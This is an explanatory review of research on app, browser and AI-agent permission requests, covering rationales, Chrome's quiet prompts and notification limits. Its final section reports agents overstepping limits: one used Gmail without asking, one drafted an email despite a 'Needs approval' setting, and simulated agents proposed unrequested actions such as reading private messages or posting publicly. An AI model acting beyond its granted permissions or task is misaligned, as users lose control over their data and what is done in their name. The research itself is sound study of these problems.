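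If the user taps "Not now" in a pre-prompt, the app can still show the platform's dialog later, which can suit the user too. Someone who declines to share her location when she first opens a ferry app may want to find the nearest pier a week later, and she can agree without searching the settings. But the platform's limit on repeated requests doesn't cover the developer's own screens, so an app can also keep asking her.

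Developers also have a more ordinary reason, lack of space. For *Stuck in the Permissions With You*, Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid (2023) interviewed 19 app developers, one of whom complained that "the official dialogue has minimal space". The researchers note that Apple recommends an extra screen before sensitive requests, but that this requires extra taps from the user.

Pre-prompts can make grant rates misleading. Suppose 100 people use an app and 40 of them want to share their location. Without a pre-prompt, all 100 see the platform's dialog and 40 agree, so the grant rate is 40%. With a pre-prompt, 50 people tap "Not now" and only the other 50, including the 40 who want to share, see the dialog. The grant rate rises to 80%, although the same 40 people share their location.

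### Purpose texts on the iPhone

In 2014, Tan and colleagues showed 568 smartphone users screenshots of iPhone permission requests with and without a purpose text. People approved 74% of the requests that had one and 66% of those that didn't, according to Xu's summary in *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, a set of university class slides.

Participants also saw a permission request from an invented app, Party Planner, with one of 14 explanations of its purpose. People rated some explanations higher than others, but approval rates did not differ significantly between them. Xu concludes that people usually don't care what the explanations say or don't understand them. That conclusion is too strong. If each participant saw only one explanation, only about 40 people saw each, so the experiment could have missed fairly large differences.

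Few developers used purpose texts at the time. The researchers analysed 4,400 free apps and found a purpose text in only 19% of those that requested access to protected data. Of 30 iPhone developers they questioned, 17 said they knew about the feature and seven had used it.

### Explanation and timing together

An explanation may matter less if the user can already see why the app is asking. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues tested this in *Explanation Beats Context* (2021) with 473 people in the United States. Each person clicked through interactive mock-ups of four apps, from a set of 30, and said whether they would grant the permission each app requested.

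The request came either upfront, when the app opened, or in context, when the participant tried to use the feature that needed it. It came with or without a rationale, such as that the app needed the phone's location to find nearby bus stops. Every participant was assigned all four combinations in random order, and the researchers analysed 1,824 answers.

A rationale multiplied the odds of a grant by 2.73, and asking in context multiplied them by 1.48. The paper describes these effects as increases of 173% and 48%, but they are increases in the odds, which are the number of grants for each refusal. The change in the grant rate was much smaller. The researchers' model predicts that people would grant 74% of upfront requests without a rationale, or about 2.85 for each one they refuse. With both a rationale and better timing, the odds become:

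2.85 × 2.73 × 1.48 ≈ 11.5

That is a grant rate of 92%. The same method gives the two rates in between:

| | Upfront | In context |
|---|---|---|
| Without a rationale | 74% | About 81% |
| With a rationale | About 89% | 92% |

Rationales also made people feel better informed, especially when the request came upfront. Their ratings on a seven-point scale rose by 0.66 points upfront but only 0.29 in context. Ratings of how clear the purpose was rose by 0.93 points upfront and 0.56 in context. This is probably because someone who has just tapped "find nearby stops" already has a good idea of why the app wants their location, while someone on an opening screen does not. However, a rationale multiplied the odds of a grant by about the same factor at either moment.

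Most developers were using the least effective combination, an upfront request without a rationale. Elbitar and colleagues ran popular Android apps automatically and found 2,569 permission requests, of which 70% came upfront and only 16% had a rationale. The 70% is probably too high, because upfront requests are easier for an automatic tool to find.

The participants answered hypothetical questions about mock-ups and risked nothing by agreeing. But in the field study by Cao and colleagues, people also refused explained requests about half as often as unexplained ones. Developers chose which requests to explain, so some of that difference may come from differences between the apps rather than from the explanations.

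### Promises, reasons and politeness

In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar and colleagues tested 320 rationales on 960 people from 31 countries. Each person saw four, one each for the camera, location, microphone and storage. Every request came with a rationale, so the study compares wordings and can't show what happens without one.

With the plainest wording, such as "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly," the odds of a grant were 1.76, which means a typical participant would grant about 64% of such requests. The researchers then measured how changes to the wording affected these odds.

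| Change to the wording | Odds of a grant | How people felt about their decision |
|---|---|---|
| A specific purpose, such as scanning documents | × 1.12 (not significant) | Better informed and more satisfied |
| A promise that no personal data leaves the phone | × 1.43 | Better informed and more in control |
| A reminder that people can change permissions later | × 1.28 | More in control |
| A mention of the privacy policy | × 1.07 (not significant) | Better informed |
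| "We would like" access, instead of access "is needed" | × 0.71 | No significant change |

The promise had the largest positive effect and would raise the grant rate from about 64% to 72%. Participants had no way to check it, but if true, it is very useful information, because a photo that stays on the phone can do much less harm than one on a company's server.

The privacy policy result is more troubling because people felt better informed even though the text told them only that they could find more information on the website, without a link. The researchers suggest that people may take the mention of a policy as a sign of openness, or may assume that in real life they could look it up.

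The paper doesn't support the announcement by CISPA, the German research centre behind the study, that developers could expect more approvals if they gave a specific purpose. The researchers say that a specific purpose may have no effect on grants, or one too small for their study to detect. Wording, people's privacy concerns and their past experiences together explained only about 5% of the variation in their decisions.

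### Explanations on websites

Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues (2025), in *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem*, studied real decisions in Chrome on desktop computers. Two of the researchers worked at Google. The team started with over 770,000 web addresses where people had seen permission prompts, and found about 3,600 different explanatory texts and 749 designs. They estimate about 85,000 of the pages used an explanation.

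The researchers then compared these explanations with Chrome's records of how people responded. The analysis of texts used records for about 2,700 pages, and the analysis of designs used records for 242 sites with explanations. The grant rates are percentages of all prompts, including those people ignored or dismissed, so they aren't comparable with rates for phone dialogs, which people can't ignore in the same way.

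After adjusting for the type of permission, the researchers found that grant rates were 8 percentage points higher on pages with a neutral explanation than on pages with none, and 18 points higher with a positive one. Design made a bigger difference. Grant rates were 41 points higher when the site covered its page with an overlay before or during the browser's prompt, and 33 points higher with a full-screen explanation. They were 9 points lower when a site offered an alternative, such as typing in an address instead of sharing a location, which is worse for a website that wants data but probably better for its visitors.

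The study can't show how much of these differences the explanations caused. Before the adjustment, the median grant rate was 12.5% for pages with a neutral explanation and 15.1% for pages with none. Adjusting for the permission reversed that order because people grant some permissions far more often than others, and different kinds of pages request different permissions. The adjustment doesn't remove other differences, such as how well people know a site or how obviously it needs the access. The records were also about a year and a half newer than the copies of the pages, so some explanations may have changed by then.

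Pre-prompts can also raise the grant rate without more people agreeing, as in the example of the 100 app users. People who stop at a website's own screen never see Chrome's prompt, so they don't appear in Chrome's records. This is less likely to explain higher grant rates for overlays that appear alongside the prompt. But some of those overlays stay on the page until the visitor responds, so people may agree just to get rid of them.

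Some explanations also annoyed people. In a separate Chrome survey, when a website had first shown a dialog of its own, the odds that people described the permission prompt as not annoying were about a third as high, and the odds that they found the decision easy were lower by a similar amount. These results come from a few hundred answers, and the researchers warn that confirming which explanations work will require controlled experiments.

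Grant rates were 20 points lower when a website stressed the consequences of refusing, and the researchers advise against doing so. This evidence is particularly weak because it comes from only five pages. In the controlled experiment with 960 people, describing what the app could not do without access did not significantly affect whether people granted it. People were also slightly more satisfied with their decisions after reading that description than after reading what access would allow.

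### Feeling informed and being informed

These experiments measured whether people felt informed or found the purpose clear, not whether an explanation taught them what a permission covers. People can be wrong on both counts. For example, a sentence about scanning documents wouldn't correct the belief, common in Shen and colleagues' survey, that camera access includes stored photos.

In the 2021 experiment, Elbitar and colleagues asked people what the rationale was about. Only 49% of the answers included at least part of it, and 45% were unrelated to it. The effects were much the same among people who remembered at least one rationale, so they did not come only from people who had paid no attention.

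Many people (37%) also thought the explanation came from the phone's operating system, while 57% correctly named the developer. This mistake matters because people may trust a promise more if they think Google or Apple made it. It is even easier to make on an iPhone, where the developer's text appears inside Apple's dialog.

The 2021 experiment couldn't show whether explanations help people decide or just persuade them to agree, because the researchers had checked how the apps used the data and written plausible reasons for every request. A better experiment would also include requests that apps have no good reason to make. For example, researchers could show people a torch app and a messaging app that both request contacts, each with and without an explanation. If explanations helped people decide, they would raise grants mainly for the messaging app. An equal rise for both apps would mean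 the explanations were persuading people instead.

### What developers misunderstand

A developer can also give a wrong explanation by mistake. Tahaei and colleagues found that some of the 19 developers they studied couldn't tell similar permissions apart. Many of those who built iPhone apps were unsure whether two photo permissions gave access to all photos or only particular ones. Others were confused about precise and approximate location. Some requested every similar permission to keep their app from crashing.

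Developers also build apps with libraries, which are packages of other people's code and can bring their own permissions. One developer submitted an app to Google Play, received a warning about permissions, and recalled thinking, "I have never put these permissions inside the app." A library had added them, and it still worked after the developer removed the unnecessary ones. A developer who doesn't know that a library requests access can't explain what the library does with the data.

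Many of the developers tried to write clear descriptions, but some adapted ready-made text from websites or platform documentation. Others avoided making a request. A few estimated users' locations from their IP addresses when they expected users to refuse location access. A truthful explanation of the app's location permission would not have told users about this.

Some developers also assumed that people don't care about permissions as long as the app works. When Tahaei and colleagues asked 309 smartphone users in the United Kingdom about this, 81% disagreed. However, about 40% said they paid little or no attention to permission descriptions, so people may care about permissions without reading about them. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are.

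In the survey, 87% of users accepted that they were responsible for granting or refusing permissions, and many developers agreed. This view is convenient for developers, but users can be responsible only for what they could have known. A user who granted an app access to their contacts could not have foreseen that its developer would use contact details from the app to ask someone to stop harassing the developer's relative, as one developer admitted doing.

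### Informing or persuading?

The best argument for explanations is that some reasonable requests make no sense without one. An Instapaper user who wants dark mode at sunset might refuse location access only because the app didn't say why it needs it. In such cases, a higher grant rate means fewer mistaken refusals. Explanations also take little effort to provide. People are more likely to grant a request they expect, and a good explanation can prepare them for it.

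But the developer who writes an explanation usually wants people to grant the permission. In the 428 Android rationale screens that Elbitar and colleagues examined, 19% made the button for agreeing more prominent than the one for declining. More than half had only one button, which usually led to the system's dialog. On the websites, the researchers found arrows pointing to "Allow" and one explanation with a countdown. People learn nothing from these designs about how a company will use their data.

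When developers earn more if people agree, their explanations can be misleading or unclear, as Apple's tracking permission shows. Since iOS 14.5, apps have had to ask before they can use an iPhone's advertising identifier, a number that lets companies link a person's activity across apps. Apple forbids rewards for agreeing and requires a clear description of how the app will use the data. In *ATTention Please!*, Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues examined the explanations that 4,000 apps gave in the permission prompt or on a screen before it, and found that only 41% followed these rules. The rest misled users, offered incentives, used confusing terms or left the purpose unclear.

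In a study with 114 iPhone users, the same researchers found that such texts could lead people to expect discounts or better features if they agreed. Many participants also believed that refusing would protect all their sensitive data, including their email address and location, but iOS strictly blocks only the advertising identifier. Apple reviews apps before it sells them, but Mohamed and colleagues point out that the system itself doesn't prevent developers from breaking Apple's rules on these texts. Websites don't have to pass a store's review.

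The evidence that explanations persuade people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they inform them. Researchers have found in several settings that people grant more permissions when given an explanation, but have shown only that people feel better informed. Elbitar and colleagues still recommend that developers promise not to misuse the data, provided the promise is true and a legally binding privacy policy backs it. They acknowledge that dishonest developers could use the same advice.

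The simplest safeguard would be to show who wrote the explanation. Elbitar and colleagues suggest putting the app's name directly before the developer's text in the permission dialog. This would correct the mistake about authorship that more than a third of their participants made, but developers could still give false explanations.

App stores could also check explanations automatically against what apps do if developers provided the explanations in a structured format, as Elbitar and colleagues propose. They also want permission requests to show whether anyone has verified the developer's privacy policy. A reviewer could check a promise that no personal data will leave the phone by running the app and watching what it sends. A promise to use someone's location only for weather forecasts is much harder to check, because the reviewer can't see what happens to the data on the company's servers.

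## How did browsers respond to unwanted notification requests?

Browsers made notification requests less conspicuous, or held them back until the user interacted with the page. Chrome later began removing permission from sites whose notifications people ignored.

### Why websites ask on arrival

A website with notification permission can send messages to someone's phone or computer even when its page is closed. The permission remains in place after the visit, and the website loses little by asking for it. If a news site asks all of its 100,000 new visitors a month as the page loads, and 10% agree, it gains 10,000 people it can invite back every day.

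Sites can lose visitors by asking for notification permission. Mozilla's *Reducing Notification Permission Prompt Spam in Firefox* (2019) reports that almost 19% of notification prompts in a test version of the browser led people to leave the site immediately. But some of those people would probably have left anyway, and the owner of a site that depends on repeat visits may accept the loss.

*"Shhh...be quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) describes websites that disguised notification requests as chat windows or withheld content until visitors agreed. The researchers, who worked at Google, also analysed usage data that Chrome sends to the company. In March 2020, notifications accounted for 74% of all permission prompts. People granted 10% of the notification prompts they saw on desktop computers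 and 21% on Android, and denied, dismissed or ignored the rest. These rates cover more than 800 million prompts.

The researchers also worked out how the average user responded:

| Response to notification prompts | Desktop | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 12% | 23% |
| Denied | 15% | 54% |
| Dismissed (closed without an answer) | 37% | 19% |
| Ignored | 36% | 3% |

The design of the prompt probably explains much of the difference. On desktop computers, people could keep reading with the prompt open, while on Android it blocked the page. But people also visit different websites on their phones, and the telemetry can't separate the two causes.

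In the Firefox test version, people accepted about 85% of requests for the camera or microphone, but fewer than 3% of requests to send notifications.

### Firefox's rule that the user must act first

Since version 72, Firefox has shown the notification prompt only after the user clicks, taps or presses a key on the page. If a site asks earlier, Firefox displays a small icon in the address bar that the user can click to see the request.

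Mozilla based the rule on several studies from 2019. In one month, an earlier version of Firefox had shown 1.45 billion notification prompts, and people accepted 23.66 million of them, or 1.6%. When Mozilla tried the rule in Nightly, a test version, people accepted 52% of the prompts they saw for the first time on a site. In the ordinary version, which didn't yet have the rule, existing users accepted 24% of first-time prompts that followed an action, and new users accepted 56%.

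Mozilla also found that about 85% of accepted prompts came from people who had never clicked "Not Now" for that site. Asking again therefore brought websites few subscribers, and Firefox 70 replaced "Not Now" with "Never".

The higher acceptance rates don't show that people made better decisions, because websites that wait for a click may have better reasons to send notifications. In *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, Harbach (2024) looked into this with data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome, which didn't require a click first. People allowed 19.9% of notification requests that came within five seconds of an action on the page, compared with 10.4% of the others. For location requests, the figures were 27.4% and 9.0%.

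But in surveys, people who had acted before the prompt appeared did not find the decision easier and were no more likely to give a good reason for it. They were only slightly surer why the site was asking. Harbach's explanation is that any click counts, even one unrelated to the request. This was also the objection at the W3C meeting.

Even so, the rule would have affected most requests in Chrome, where about 84% of prompts for notifications, location, the camera and the microphone followed no recent user action. Google was testing a similar rule for Android in January 2026, according to *Chrome for Android tests gesture-only permission prompts to block notification popups* (Venkat, 2026).

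### Why people allow, deny, dismiss or ignore a request

Harbach's surveys appeared a few seconds after people had responded to a prompt and drew 25,706 usable answers. Of these, 9,199 concerned how annoying and how difficult the decision was, and 16,507 concerned people's reasons. People could select several reasons:

| Reason | Allowed | Denied | Dismissed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the feature, or saw no need for it | 46.5% | 54.1% | 41.5% | 30.6% |
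| Trusted the developer, or did not | 38.7% | 23.1% | 15.7% | 13.7% |
| Could decide later | Not offered | 32.6% | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Wanted the prompt to go away | 6.2% | 23.2% | 25.5% | 15.5% |
| Did not notice the prompt | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered | 30.4% |
| Could not remember what they did | 8.2% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 18.8% |

Harbach classes the first three reasons as rational because the person either uses information about the request or recognizes that they don't have enough yet. 67% of people who dismissed a prompt and 51% of those who ignored one had at least one such reason. So closing a prompt can be a sensible way to wait and see whether a site's notifications are worth getting.

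The table pools similar numbers of responses for four permissions, so it makes decisions about notifications look more considered than they were. Among people who allowed notifications, 59% gave a rational reason, compared with 80% of those who allowed the camera. Someone joining a video call can see at once why the site needs the camera, but any benefit from notifications comes later. Of the people who denied notifications, 31% wanted the prompt to go away, and 58% found it at least somewhat annoying.

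Fewer than 2% of the people invited to take a survey answered it. Those who most dislike interruptions were probably the least likely to answer, so the real level of annoyance may be higher than the survey found.

### Chrome's quiet prompt

In 2020, Chrome 80 introduced a quiet prompt, a small request that did not block the page, so people could ignore it. On desktop, it was a crossed-out bell in the address bar, and on Android it was a small bar with the words "Notifications blocked". People who wanted notifications could click it and then allow them.

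Few people did. In September 2019 Bilogrevic and colleagues had tried several designs on small random samples of people who used a test version of Chrome. With the designs that Google later chose, the grant rate fell by 79% on desktop computers and 89% on Android. Google therefore decided not to use the quiet prompt for every request. Chrome showed it in three cases:

- The site was among the 5% with the lowest grant rates.
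- The user had denied three notification requests in a row, on any sites, within 28 days.
- The user had chosen quiet prompts in the settings.

For the list of sites, Google counted only grants and denials, not prompts that people dismissed or ignored. A site had to have shown at least 1,000 prompts in 28 days, and people had to have denied more than 49% of those they answered. About 500 sites qualified on desktop computers, where they produced only 3% of notification prompts, and about 2,000 qualified on Android, where they produced only 1%. The rule about three denials applied more widely, covering 14% of desktop users and 28% of Android users.

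A site could get off the list by asking at better moments. Chrome kept showing the ordinary prompt to 30% of the site's visitors so it could check whether people's responses had changed. Microsoft instead made the quiet prompt the default for every site in its Edge browser.

### What the reductions of 30% and 5% measure

Bilogrevic and colleagues tested the whole system for ten days in March 2020 with more than 40 million Chrome users, who responded to over 100 million prompts. Half of the users could see quiet prompts when one of the three conditions applied, and the other half saw only ordinary ones. The researchers report up to 30% fewer unnecessary actions and a reduction of less than 5% in grant rates. The underlying rates are less tidy:

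| Average share of prompts | Ordinary prompts only | With quiet prompts | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied, per Android user | 56.1% | 38.5% | −31% |
| Denied, per desktop user | 14.5% | 11.5% | −21% |
| Granted, per Android user | 20.1% | 19.1% | −5% |
| Granted, per desktop user | 10.0% | 9.8% | −2% |
| Granted, per website on Android | 29.8% | 27.1% | −9% |
| Granted, per website on desktop | 13.6% | 13.1% | −4% |

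The 30% fall was in how often people denied requests, not in how often websites made them. Denials were almost certain to fall somewhat, because a quiet prompt leaves notifications blocked unless the person acts. On Android, the average share of prompts that people ignored rose from 4% to 20%. The system saved people taps, but the researchers did not ask anyone whether they felt less annoyed.

The 5% limit holds for the average user but not for the average website on Android, whose grant rate fell by 9%. Both averages include the many prompts that didn't change, so the loss was probably much larger among people who saw the quiet version. The researchers don't report that loss separately. They also can't say how many of the lost grants people would have wanted, since an Android user may have tapped "Allow" on the old prompt only to get to the page.

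The paper's figures for the fall in denials per website are unreliable because its results section gives 22.5% for Android and 30% for desktop computers, while its conclusion swaps the two.

### Predicting refusals on the device

To quiet more requests, Google replaced the rule about three denials with a machine-learning model that runs on the user's own device. Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Interrupt Me*, list its inputs:

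- whether the site wants to send notifications or read the user's location;
- how often the user granted, denied, dismissed and ignored ordinary prompts in the past 28 days, both overall and for this permission;
- how many ordinary prompts the user saw in that time;
- whether the user clicked or typed on the page in the five seconds before the request;
- whether the device is a computer or a phone.

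Chrome first checks its list of sites with low grant rates, then the user's settings. If neither calls for a quiet prompt, it consults the model, but only if the user has seen at least four ordinary prompts in 28 days. This minimum also keeps people from being switched to quiet prompts permanently, as happened under the old rule. Someone who sees only quiet prompts for a few weeks falls below four and starts to see ordinary ones again.

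In June 2023 the model evaluated 43% of notification prompts on desktop computers and quieted 96% of those. Harbach and colleagues report a precision of over 99%, meaning people went on to grant fewer than 1% of the quieted requests, and a recall of 96%, meaning the model quieted 96% of the requests that people did not grant.

Neither the precision nor the recall shows that the model is good at telling wanted requests from unwanted ones. The model quieted 96% of the requests it judged, and quieting the same share at random would also have given a recall of about 96%. The researchers acknowledge that the precision is high partly because people overlook quiet prompts. They had tuned the model on ordinary prompts and allowed an error rate of up to 5%. At that limit, people would have granted five of every 100 quieted requests if they had seen the ordinary prompt. They actually granted fewer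 than one, so quieting would have prevented at least four grants.

In March 2023, the researchers also surveyed desktop users just after a quiet prompt for notifications or location appeared, and kept 13,109 responses from 156 countries. In the half of the survey that asked for opinions, 84% found Chrome's action at least moderately helpful, and 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. Those who felt uneasy most often wanted more control.

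The 84% shows that people liked the idea once they had heard about it. Only 22% knew roughly why Chrome had blocked the request. Respondents were then told that Chrome had done so because of their own past choices, because most people block the site, or because its notifications may be disruptive, and they rated how helpful this was. Only about 1.3% of the people invited took part, so the 84% may not represent Chrome users in general.

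### Removing permission and limiting messages

A quiet prompt doesn't affect permissions people have already granted. In December 2022, Google identified the 30 most disruptive sites on desktop and the 30 most disruptive on phones. Chrome revoked their notification permissions and made their future requests as inconspicuous as it could.

Google announced a much broader measure in October 2025, which Android Authority's *Chrome's got a new trick to spare you from useless notifications* (2025) compared with Chrome's removal of unused camera and location permissions. But Chrome removes the notification permission only if a site sends many notifications and the user hardly engages with it, Agarwal explains in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*. A shop that sends one delivery notice a year should therefore keep its permission. Chrome also exempts websites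 that people have installed as apps.

Agarwal reports that people interact with less than 1% of notifications, and that total clicks hardly changed in Google's tests. This suggests that few of the lost messages mattered, but clicks are an imperfect measure because someone can read a football score or a storm warning without tapping the notification.

Since January 2026 Google has also limited how fast disruptive sites can send messages. Kochman (2026), in *Increasing web push notification value with rate limits*, describes three factors that Google calculates daily: how many messages a site sends relative to the time people spend there, how many permission prompts it shows relative to that time, and how much people engage with the site. The limit lasts one day after a site's first disruptive day, seven days after the second and 14 days after any later one. The count of disruptive days resets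 after 42 days without one.

The limit is generous, since Google lets even a disruptive site send at least 1,000 messages a minute, or 1.44 million a day. A site with 100,000 subscribers could send each of them 14 messages a day. The limit mainly restrains very large senders, so people who get too many messages from a small site have to rely on the removal of permissions.

Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026) report in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* that Google's measures cut notifications on Android by more than 7 billion a day in 2026 alone. The measures also include finding networks of sites that work together to send scams and revoking their permissions. Google doesn't say how many notifications remain, how it estimated the fall or how much each measure contributed. If people would have interacted with 1% of those notifications, they lost 70 million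 useful or at least interesting messages a day. The true number is probably much lower, because Google targets senders that people ignore.

### A lighter prompt for every site on Android

In July 2026 Google announced that Chrome 155 would replace the ordinary notification prompt on Android. The old prompt took over the screen until the user allowed or blocked notifications, according to Android Authority's *Chrome on Android is about to tame those annoying notification prompts* (2026). The new one is a small box at the top of the window with "Allow" and "Manage" buttons, and it disappears if the user ignores it. Once a site has asked, the user can also turn on its notifications from Chrome's site controls.

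Google had once made Chrome's notification prompt more intrusive instead. On Android, it replaced a prompt that slid up from the edge of the screen with a full-screen one, to discourage sites from asking on a first visit. OneSignal, which sends notifications for websites, responded by adding its own slide-up prompt before Chrome's, so its customers could keep asking on arrival. When a site asked at a bad time, the visitor had to deal with Chrome's larger prompt before reading the page.

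Agarwal and Sartori (2026), in the announcement *Lighter notification prompts on Android*, write that people understood the new prompt about as well as the old one and that it caused "significantly lower user friction". They give no figures for either claim and don't say how many people took part, what Google asked them, or how the new design affects the grant rate. Similar comprehension could also mean that people understand both prompts badly. In 2021 Bilogrevic and colleagues thought that users might not realise that Chrome reuses their answer on every later visit.

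Souders (2026) announced in *Chrome for Android Update* on 23 September that Chrome 155 had reached a small percentage of Android users. The note mentions only stability and performance improvements, so it doesn't show how many people had the new prompt by then.

### Who decides which requests people notice?

Quiet prompts let browser makers influence which requests people notice, so people may miss requests they would have granted. Chrome's model doesn't use the site's identity, so it may treat a messaging service like a spam site. Harbach and colleagues found that even people who usually denied requests were more likely to grant those from a small sample of 15 popular websites. The list of sites relies on other people's choices, so someone who wants alerts from a site gets a barely visible prompt if most other visitors said no.

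People can still open a quiet request from the address bar, restore a permission that Chrome has removed, or switch these features off, but only if they know about these controls. In the survey of desktop users, 51% had not noticed the quiet prompt. When asked what they would try first to allow the request, only 40% picked a step that would have helped. About a third of those who saw the standard quiet prompt were at least moderately likely to want the notifications or location access but didn't pick a useful step. Some would have worked it out by trial and error. The researchers planned to change the label from "Notifications blocked" to "Use notifications?", which at least makes clear that the user still has a choice.

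A better defence of quiet prompts is that every design affects what people notice. Among people who ignored an ordinary notification prompt on desktop computers, 23% said they hadn't seen it. A prompt that blocks the page is hard to miss, but it makes people answer before they know whether they want to hear from the site again. If browsers did nothing, websites would decide when to interrupt people, and most of them ask without waiting for the user to do anything.

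The harm from wrongly quieting a request also matters. Someone who misses a notification request can still use the site and usually loses little, but a missed location request can make a shop finder look broken. The case for quieting location prompts is therefore weaker, though the model also quiets about a fifth of them on desktop computers.

Google could measure the harm these mistakes do. To collect new training data, Chrome ignores the model's prediction for a share of requests and shows the ordinary prompt. The grant rate for those requests would show how many grants the quiet prompt prevents, but Harbach and colleagues don't report it. A few weeks later, Google could ask the people who said yes whether they were still glad to receive the notifications.

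## How do people answer permission requests from AI agents?

People approve most of what AI agents ask to do, including many actions that go beyond the task they gave the agent. The evidence comes from imagined scenarios, from one company's records and tests of its own product, and from public reports of agents damaging files. Only the company's records measure how often people approve real requests, and the company published them while arguing for fewer prompts.

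### What agents ask for and how long a yes lasts

An agent acts through tools, which are functions that let its language model read a file, run a command or send an email. The program around the model can carry out each action, block it or ask the user first. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight might see requests to read their calendar, share their passport number with a booking service and email the itinerary to a colleague.

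In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex and the two modes of ChatGPT. They connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account and gave the desktop agents a local folder. They repeated the same tasks under each permission setting, then revoked the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

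| Agent | What the user could choose | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each action | "Needs approval" did not always produce a prompt |
| Claude Cowork | Whether to allow actions such as deleting files in a folder | The user could not take the permission back |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve or refuse each action | The user could not approve actions in advance |
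| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | The agent used Gmail in its remote browser without asking |
| Codex | Approve actions one by one, or let a model review them | Model review applied to every tool in the session |

With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking for approval, and its log marked the action as not requiring it. The researchers reproduced this at least three times. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had no way of knowing that a model was answering some approval requests for them, and couldn't stop it without cutting off the tool.

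In Cowork, a new session starts without the permissions from earlier ones. But if the user reopens an old session, the agent still has the access it received there.

The same answer can last for different lengths of time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, "Yes, don't ask again" lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but applies permanently within the project for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to list or delete files), according to Anthropic's documentation. Reading files needs no approval. Some prompts offer only a one-time yes because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code offers a longer approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would allow.

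Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposals, mostly from researchers, for systems that would let users set an agent's permissions. Five predict rules from the user's request and other context, without asking the user for any. Only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

### Sharing personal data in imagined scenarios

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked what data people would let an agent share. They recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research, and removed two because of invalid responses. Participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant of the future. In 20 questions, the assistant wanted to use their data with tools such as a shopping site or a tax program. For each type of data, they could agree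 or refuse, and could either make that answer permanent ("always share" or "never share") or have the assistant check with them again on the next occasion.

In five of the 20 questions, the researchers included data that the task did not need, to simulate a mistake by the agent or a tool that requests too much. They warned participants that this could happen and opened the study with privacy questions to make them more cautious. Participants therefore had more encouragement to be careful than most people who see a real prompt, although they had nothing at stake.

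| Domain | "Always share" | "Never share" |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| All domains | 33.8% | 10.7% |

People usually agreed to share their data for the banking tool, although they chose "always" only 24.8% of the time. They chose "yes, but ask me next time" another 50.6% of the time, so they shared the data in about three quarters of cases. For the film database, they shared it in 92%. The two tools differed by about 34 percentage points in "always" answers but only about 17 in all yes answers. Many people were willing to share their financial details but wanted to decide each time.

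Answers also varied within a domain. For travel, people chose "always" for 43.9% of requests involving their calendar but only 17.8% of those involving their cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. A single rule for all travel requests would therefore have suited few people.

Almost all participants (97.0%) shared unnecessary data at least once, and 90% did so for at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Nobody gave exactly the right access throughout. But the researchers decided what each task needed, and some of the mistakes were harmless. For example, participants unnecessarily shared the name of their workspace in a program such as Slack in 88.9% of cases.

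People also withheld data that tasks did need, such as a child's name (65.1% of the time) or a Social Security number (46.3%). The researchers call this under-permissioning, but it is not necessarily a mistake, because a parent may prefer to do without a service rather than share a child's name.

Participants also picked out the data that they thought an agent would need for a task. This allowed the researchers to compare their answers with what they believed:

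| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | How often they shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

When people mistakenly thought a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time, which shows that a mistaken belief about what a task needs can make people share too much. Wu and colleagues infer from this figure that many users believe an agent even when it is wrong, but the figure doesn't quite show that, because the participants had judged the data necessary themselves. People also shared 38% of the data they had correctly recognised as unnecessary, so better explanations would not solve the whole problem.

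The researchers also report that an agent's mistakes made people more cautious. On the questions with unnecessary data, 25.6% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 17.2% on the questions without it. Some of that difference is probably an artefact, because there were three times as many questions without unnecessary data, which gave people more chances to choose "always share" at least once. The results for "never share" are more convincing, because 78.8% chose it at least once on the questions with unnecessary data, compared with 68.0% on the others, even though they had fewer chances to do so.

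### Approving actions that nobody requested

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how people respond when an agent does things that are not part of its task. The 113 participants, all from the United States and none in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond them.

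One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and then saw prompts only for actions covered by an "ask" rule.

| Action beyond the task | Approved when people answered every request | Approved when a model screened requests | Approved when people had set rules |
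|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

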